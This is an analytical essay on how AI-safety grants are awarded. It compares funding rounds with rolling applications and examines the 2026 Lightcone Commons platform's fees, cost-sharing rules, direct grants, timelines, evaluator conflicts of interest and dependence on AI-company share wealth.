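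Suppose 100 people apply to a round that announces its decisions 40 days after the deadline. Evaluators can settle 60 of the applications in the first week. Another 30 take a month, and the last 10 need references, legal advice or a specialist's opinion that will take three months. The first 60 applicants wait almost five weeks after their applications are settled. On day 40 the evaluators still know too little about the last 10, so they have to guess or refuse.

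An organiser can reduce both problems by sending easy refusals in the first week, as the sift in the British timetable allowed, and moving hard cases to the next round. But moving a case helps little if the next round is a year away. Early acceptances are also awkward, because each one spends money before the evaluators have seen what else they could fund.

The main argument for rounds is that an evaluator who sees every application together can pick the best, whereas one who decides as applications arrive has to guess whether something better is coming. For example, a fund might be able to afford two projects and receive one application at the start of each month for six months. The projects are worth 5, 3, 8, 4, 9 and 6 points, in that order. To decide on each application as it arrives, the fund has to choose a funding bar in advance. In a round, it decides on all six at the end of the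 sixth month.

| Method | Projects funded | Value with no loss from delay | Value if projects lose 5% a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round | 8 and 9 | 17 | 14.5 |
| Rolling, bar of 5 | 5 and 8 | 13 | 12.7 |
| Rolling, bar of 7 | 8 and 9 | 17 | 16.6 |
| Rolling, bar of 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.8 |

The last column assumes that a rolling fund takes half a month to decide. In the round, the 8-point project waits four months and loses a fifth of its value, while the 9-point project waits two months and loses a tenth. The round still does better than a rolling fund with a badly chosen bar, but worse than one with a good bar. (The fund with a bar of 9 has money left over, which it could spend the following year, so the table is a little harsh on it.)

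The choice between rounds and rolling applications depends on how well a rolling fund can predict its applications and income. For example, the LTFF had to raise its bar at the end of 2022, after funding many weaker projects earlier that year. Rolling applications were only partly to blame, since the fund could not have foreseen the collapse of FTX and would also have spent too freely in a round held in the spring of 2022. Rounds also let a fund compare only the applications that arrive for the same deadline.

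The comparison is also less exact than the example's points suggest. Reviewers' scores are unreliable, especially near the cut-off, so a round may still rank the middle applications poorly. A round should help most when a few excellent projects stand out and the fund would otherwise have run out of money before their applications arrived.

### Whether one fund should try to do both

Hepburn agreed that quick grants and careful comparison are both useful, but thought that separate services should provide them. If he set up a fund, he would run it in rounds and accept that it could not help people who needed a very fast answer or a long investigation. He thought the LTFF had ended up serving everybody for historical reasons, was struggling to do so, and was crowding out new funders that might have served one group well.

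Another of his reasons was that a fund using one form and process for both a $3,000 travel request and a two-year research programme can honestly say only that it usually replies within some weeks. A fund that handles just one of these can give a date that applicants can plan around.

The weakness of Hepburn's proposal is that every fund would need its own paid staff, and Lightspeed's organisers could not find the money to keep even one fast programme going. Applicants would also have to work out which fund was right for them, and several of the best may not fit clearly into one fund. The LTFF's rolling application form was slow for some people, but they knew where to apply.

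SFF, Astralis and the Alignment Project have each tried to combine speed with comparison between applications. SFF lets individuals commit some money early and leaves the rest to a round. Astralis reads applications as they arrive but has a fixed deadline. The Alignment Project screens short applications first, then compares only the shortlist in depth.

Astralis's version disadvantages people who apply late. It told applicants to apply early, and each grant it makes before the deadline leaves less money for the rest. If it spends freely at first, a strong application in the last week may be held to a higher standard than a weaker one was in the first. If it holds money back to prevent this, some early applicants will still have to wait to be compared with later ones.

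## Lightcone Commons and the return to regular rounds in 2026

Lightcone returned to grantmaking in July 2026 with Lightcone Commons, an online platform on which several funders share applications, evaluators and costs. Habryka planned a round every three months and expected the first to give away $15 million to $25 million, roughly twice as much as Lightspeed Grants. He launched the platform because many new donors were on their way and because he was dissatisfied with parts of SFF's process.

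### Donors with shares in AI companies

The new donors are people who own shares in AI companies. Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, explained in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that staff of Anthropic and OpenAI would soon be able to sell shares, and that many of them would want to fund work on the risks of AI. He expected most to be busy and to have no experience of grantmaking. He thought that without help they would pick safe, well-known charities, hand their money to cautious institutions, or give little away for years.

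Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stake, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard also cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving.

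Much of that money will presumably go to other causes, such as global health. But 1% of it would be $370 million a year, about three times what the four main funders of AI safety gave in 2022.

### Nine minutes per application at SFF

SFF asks its evaluators to spend 30 hours on a round. In 2026 they had more than 200 applications to consider, even after speculators had filtered the pool, which left less than nine minutes for each. That is not much more than Fast Grants' reviewers had. Mowshowitz says he has consistently worked more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt very short of time. SFF's procedures made evaluators return to every application more than once, which took up much of their time. He thought the process "was clearly breaking down" but still viewed it positively overall. The projects were much better than in earlier years, there was more money, and AI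 tools helped a lot.

Habryka's main remedy is to let evaluators specialise. On Lightcone Commons, they can ignore applications outside their field and don't have to attend meetings. Applicants don't need a speculation grant to get into the round.

An SFF organiser thought the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, described SFF unfairly, and corrected three points in the comments. SFF's evaluators can add an application that has no speculation grant. They have to skim every application but not evaluate each one in depth, and they don't have to use a scoring rubric. The organiser guessed that Habryka had heard about a checklist of seven features of useful notes, which an AI tool used to suggest improvements.

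Habryka removed the claim about the rubric and reworded the other two. He still would not tell an applicant that a speculation grant was optional "in any meaningful way". The corrections make SFF look less rigid, but the workload is still a problem. Skimming 200 applications takes a big share of 30 hours, and Mowshowitz had just done it when he complained.

Specialising may not be enough if Lightcone Commons grows. In the launch post, Lightcone talks about soliciting thousands of applications and asks evaluators for at least 20 to 30 hours a round, plus 40 to 50 hours when they first join. An evaluator who spent 30 hours on 1,000 applications would have less than two minutes for each. Evaluators will therefore depend on initial screening by Lightcone's staff, who read each application as it arrives, give it ratings of one to five stars and tag it by subject. Staff also attach a score from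 Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text.

A commenter asked whether these ratings would steer money according to the staff's tastes. They probably will to some extent, because an evaluator short of time will open the five-star applications first. Evaluators who distrust the ratings can build their own AI tools for sorting applications, and Lightcone pays for the computing.

### A pitch to funders

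Lightspeed's publicity in 2023 was about saving applicants trouble, while the Lightcone Commons site mostly addresses funders. The site describes three problems. Two affect funders, who find it hard to identify good projects and would each rather pay last. The third is that applying for grants is "a terrible experience", with an average wait of more than six months. The site gives no source for that average, which is far longer than the LTFF's median of 29 days in 2023 but close to the six to eight months that SFF's main round takes.

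A funder can read every application and almost every evaluation before committing money, and can leave at any time. Habryka invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. He estimates that a funder needs two or three hours if they bring an evaluator they already trust, about ten if they choose among the platform's evaluators, and about 50 if they pick projects directly.

His list of funders for the first round was tentative:

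| Funder | Amount planned in July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| First anonymous donor | at least $3M |
| Second anonymous donor | at least $2M |
| LTFF | about $2M |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) | about $2M |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

These sums total about $24.3 million, 59% of it from funders other than Tallinn. Lightspeed never publicly named a second donor, so Lightcone Commons had already done better at recruiting funders before its first round closed. But the plan was still fragile, because without Moskovitz the funders other than Tallinn would have given about $9.3 million, and Tallinn's condition would have failed unless someone gave more than planned.

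### Applying, or being found

The form has four required sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistical details. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that applying "takes a few minutes", compared with the one or two hours that Lightspeed suggested. A few minutes is realistic for someone who can paste in an existing proposal, but everyone else still has to work out a budget. Applicants can keep editing after they submit, as they could in 2023.

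Some people don't have to apply. Lightcone imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, an open platform where projects seeking money post their plans and others comment on them. It emailed those applicants instructions for editing their entries. Evaluators can also recommend anyone, whether or not that person has applied. Applications submitted through a separate Lightcone Commons page, *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, enter both the standard round and a themed fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought.

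Sharing applications spares people from rewriting the same plan for five funders. But if funders read the same application and each other's comments, one funder's bad first impression can influence the others. In 2023, anyone who applied to both SFF and Lightspeed got two independent judgements. By default, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor can see an application, and any of them may say publicly that the person applied. Lightcone Commons advises applicants to leave out highly sensitive information and have evaluators ask for it.

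Individuals, companies and foreign projects can all apply, but Habryka warned that paying people in Russia or India is close to impossible. An applicant in India suggested hiring researchers there under a contract for services, since the country's restrictions on foreign donations exempt ordinary commercial payments. Habryka replied that this might be a lot easier and that he would look into it.

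### The 5% fee

Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators who recommended the grants. On a $10 million round, the fee is $500,000, the amount Habryka had said Lightspeed needed for a year, but Lightcone keeps only $300,000 of it. If funders give $20 million through the platform every three months, Lightcone's share is $2.4 million a year, before the discounts it offers to its largest funders.

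A reader of Mowshowitz's post wondered why an organisation that always seemed close to bankruptcy was launching a service that others would depend on. The fee is a good answer if the rounds reach the planned size, because Lightcone was spending about $3 million a year in 2024. If they don't, Lightcone still has to run the platform. Because funders can leave at any time, Lightcone cannot count on the income from one quarter to the next.

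Lightspeed paid evaluators $20,000 each, however much money they influenced. An evaluator on Lightcone Commons earns that by directing $1 million. If seven evaluators shared a $20 million round equally, each would get about $57,000 for a minimum of 60 to 80 hours in their first round. (The real figure would be lower, since some funders choose projects themselves and the biggest get a discount.)

Paying evaluators a percentage should attract better ones, and it rewards those whom funders trust. It also gives every evaluator a reason to persuade funders to give more. An evaluator who honestly reports that only $500,000 worth of the available projects should be funded loses money by doing so. Funders may notice weak projects added to the bottom of the list if they have read the evaluator's reasoning, but they may miss them if they spend ten hours on the whole round.

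### Splitting costs by size of budget

Each evaluator ranks projects in a funding order, a list of what they would pay for first, second and so on if the money were theirs alone. Funders can make their own lists, which can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might give to one evaluator's choices until the remaining ones are no better than a second evaluator's, and then give to both evaluators' choices.

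When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $2 million and wants a project to get up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and wants it to get up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone:

| | First $100,000 | Next $50,000 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
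| Funder with $2M | $66,667 | $0 | $66,667 |
| Funder with $1M | $33,333 | $50,000 | $83,333 |

Under Lightspeed's rule, which split shared costs equally, they would have paid $50,000 and $100,000.

The change matters most to small donors. If Tallinn and Telleen-Lawton both wanted to fund a $50,000 project, an equal split would cost each of them $25,000, an eighth of Telleen-Lawton's $200,000 budget. Under the new rule, Telleen-Lawton pays about $980 and Tallinn pays the rest. A donor with $200,000 can therefore join a round with a billionaire and still spend nearly all of that money on projects the billionaire would not have funded.

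Funders of similar size can still gain by leaving out a project they like. Tallinn could save $200,000 by letting Moskovitz pay for a $300,000 project that both of them want. Mowshowitz thinks it will be obvious if anyone games the system, which is more plausible with eight funders than with eighty.

No funder or evaluator can veto a grant, so, as with SFF's method, one enthusiast with enough money can fund a project that everybody else thinks is dangerous. Lightcone may decline to handle a payment, but the funder can then pay the project directly. Lightcone Commons has no general ban like SFF's 2026 restriction on early grants to advocacy groups, although each funder can restrict their own money.

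### Direct grants and how a round repays them

A funder can give chosen people, called direct grantors, a budget to make grants immediately and on their own. The funder decides whether each grant gets a personal review, a simple checklist review by Lightcone's staff, or no review.

The next round then repays the grantor out of whatever it awards the project. Suppose a grantor with $100,000 gives a project $40,000:

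| Round's award to the project | Repaid to the grantor | Further money for the project | Grantor's budget afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $85,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |

The project keeps its $40,000 in every case. If the round agrees, paying first adds no extra cost for the grantor, because the funders who want the project split the cost as they would have if no one had paid early. This reduces the incentive to play donor chicken, where each funder waits for another to pay.

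When a speculator makes a very good grant, SFF's formula can return more than they spent. In Lightcone Commons, the automatic repayment stops at the original sum, so taking risks can shrink a grantor's budget but not increase it. Habryka encourages funders to correct this by adding to the budgets of grantors whose choices turn out well and by partly repaying near misses. How much risk grantors take with direct grants will depend on whether funders do this.

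### Slower on paper than Lightspeed

Measured by its published timetable, the main round of Lightcone Commons is slower than Lightspeed's was:

| | Lightspeed, 2023 | Lightcone Commons, round one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | 6 July | 23 August |
| Decisions due | 6 August (31 days) | about 23 October (61 days) |
| Money due | end of August (56 days) | about 23 November (92 days) |
| Quick option | answer within 14 days for those who asked | a limited number of direct grants |

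The launch post says applicants should expect money within a month of the decision, but it gives funders two months to send it. A funder can therefore pay as late as 23 December, four months after the application deadline, and still meet the commitment. Funders who never pay face a permanent ban, and Lightcone will try to find a replacement.

A commenter on the launch post pointed out that with rounds every three months and a deadline two months before each decision, applicants would wait between two and five months. The dates in the post support this, since someone who applied on 24 August would wait until about 23 January, 152 days later. Habryka replied that only the first round needed a fixed deadline, and that later waits would average about two months. He hoped to switch to monthly rounds, probably in early 2027, and cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

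An average wait of two or three weeks would be a tight schedule. If applications arrive evenly through the month, the average applicant waits about 15 days just for the round to end. That leaves evaluators almost no time to read the last applications or call a reference, so some of those applications would have to wait for the following month.

Habryka also said he would be surprised if the platform did not become the fastest funder of its size in the field by a wide margin. The first round did not show this, since the Astralis Foundation, with about half the money, promised a final decision within eight weeks of each application, a shorter wait than Lightcone Commons planned even for people who applied on the last day.

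The platform could become fast at making direct grants. In later rounds, Habryka wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. That would improve on Lightspeed's 14-day promise, which covered only the answer. The goal doesn't help unsuccessful applicants, who may hear nothing until the round ends. An applicant who had heard nothing after two weeks would know only that rejection had become more likely.

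### Round one and what comes after it

By 14 November, Lightcone Commons had announced on its site that round one's grants were decided and had posted a report on the results. The decisions therefore came at most 83 days after the deadline and about three weeks after the target date. The sums in the table of funders are what the funders planned in July to give, and the amounts they gave may differ.

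The final step, in which funders settle their amounts, was the most likely to run late, as it had in 2023. On Lightcone Commons, whenever one funder changes a budget or a ranking, all the others can respond, and the round ends only when every funder has approved the result. With eight funders, this cycle could repeat indefinitely. Habryka thought that very unlikely, but kept the power to arrange a compromise or remove a funder from the round.

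Mowshowitz expected the second round to finish in January 2027. Applications were open in November, but the application page omitted the launch post's section on deadlines and stated only that evaluators would consider proposals "once the round begins". Anyone reading only that page could not tell when to expect an answer. The omission may simply reflect the move away from fixed deadlines, but a January date would help applicants more than a flexible form.

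The timing suits Lightcone's search for donors. In January, most Anthropic employees will still be unable to give away most of their shares, so they can watch two rounds before they have much to contribute. Chen had recommended this kind of gradual start.

### Who watches the evaluators

The seven evaluators named for round one come from a small circle. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Caleb Parikh runs the LTFF and the ARM Fund, both of which funded the round. Van Nostrand had received grants from Lightspeed. Mowshowitz has taken part in four SFF rounds, and Yafah Edelman is at the research group Epoch AI. The seventh is Habryka, who also runs the platform, picks most of the evaluators and can settle a deadlock between funders. He published a longer list of people he hoped to recruit, including critics and researchers from other organisations,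 but none had agreed.

The launch post sets no rule for when evaluators must recuse themselves. Funders can ignore an evaluator they distrust, but this protects funders better than it protects applicants who compete with the evaluator's friends.

In the LessWrong post *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worried that the field was returning to the freewheeling grantmaking of 2022. Young had heard that friend groups back then performed for people with money to give, and that one regrantor had favoured people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand, but the incentive behind them is real, and direct grants recreate it. Mowshowitz also feared that people would stop speaking frankly to anyone who controls grants, though this had not happened to him at SFF.

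Young wanted evaluators to report conflicts of interest more strictly, and suggested prediction markets on whether any of Lightcone's evaluators would fail to declare an important conflict. Young also wanted someone to pay for outside investigations of large funders, including Lightcone Commons, and invited investigative journalists to apply to the platform for funding. A journalist might find it awkward to investigate the platform that arranged their grant, though this would be easier with eight separate funders than with one.

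Chen replied that the main errors of 2022 were failures to do good things, and questioned the Future Fund's decision to keep its regrantors' names private. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators use pseudonyms, though Habryka expects few will. It also lets funders and evaluators decide whether to publish their grants. SFF publishes a full list after each round. Without such a list, outsiders would struggle to check for conflicts of interest or find out what the projects achieved.

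### Whether new money makes speed more valuable

New wealth would reverse the shortage of 2023, when the LTFF had more good applications than money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety, and that they would soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That is $17 million to $33 million each a year. At Lightspeed's average grant of about $101,000, each would have to make three to six grants a week.

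Giving $5 million to an established organisation is much easier than finding fifty good projects at $100,000 each, so the likely result is bigger grants to established organisations and longer waits for other applicants. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. The careers charity was recruiting people for grantmaking jobs, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, employs many grantmakers. Lightcone Commons helps by letting part-time specialists recommend grants without joining a foundation.

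More money also makes a quick mistake less harmful in one respect. A weak grant displaces a good one when a fund can pay for only ten of thirty good projects, but it wastes little besides money when the fund can pay for all thirty. However, easy money attracts people who are better at pitching than at research, and a project that speeds up dangerous work does the same damage however rich its funder is. Plentiful money therefore strengthens the case for quick answers to small, harmless requests more than the case for quick answers in general.

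The money might also disappear before anyone spends it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote that the field's next wave of funding depends on the two companies' listings. The first question in Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals are to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted reported that the AI model Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher.

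Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI too. The two accounted for about $15 million of the $24.3 million planned for round one, and the employees Lightcone hopes to recruit hold most of their wealth in a single AI company. A crash in AI shares could hit most of the platform's eight funders in the same month, though the platform still looks much safer than a field that relied on FTX. Another of Chen's commenters thought this might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI stalled.

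Fear of a crash is a weak reason to rush individual grants. A 10% chance of losing 80% over two years is an expected loss of 8%, or about 1% for every three months of delay. Careful review could easily be worth that much. A donor can also avoid most of the risk by selling shares as soon as the company allows it and holding the cash until the evaluators have finished.
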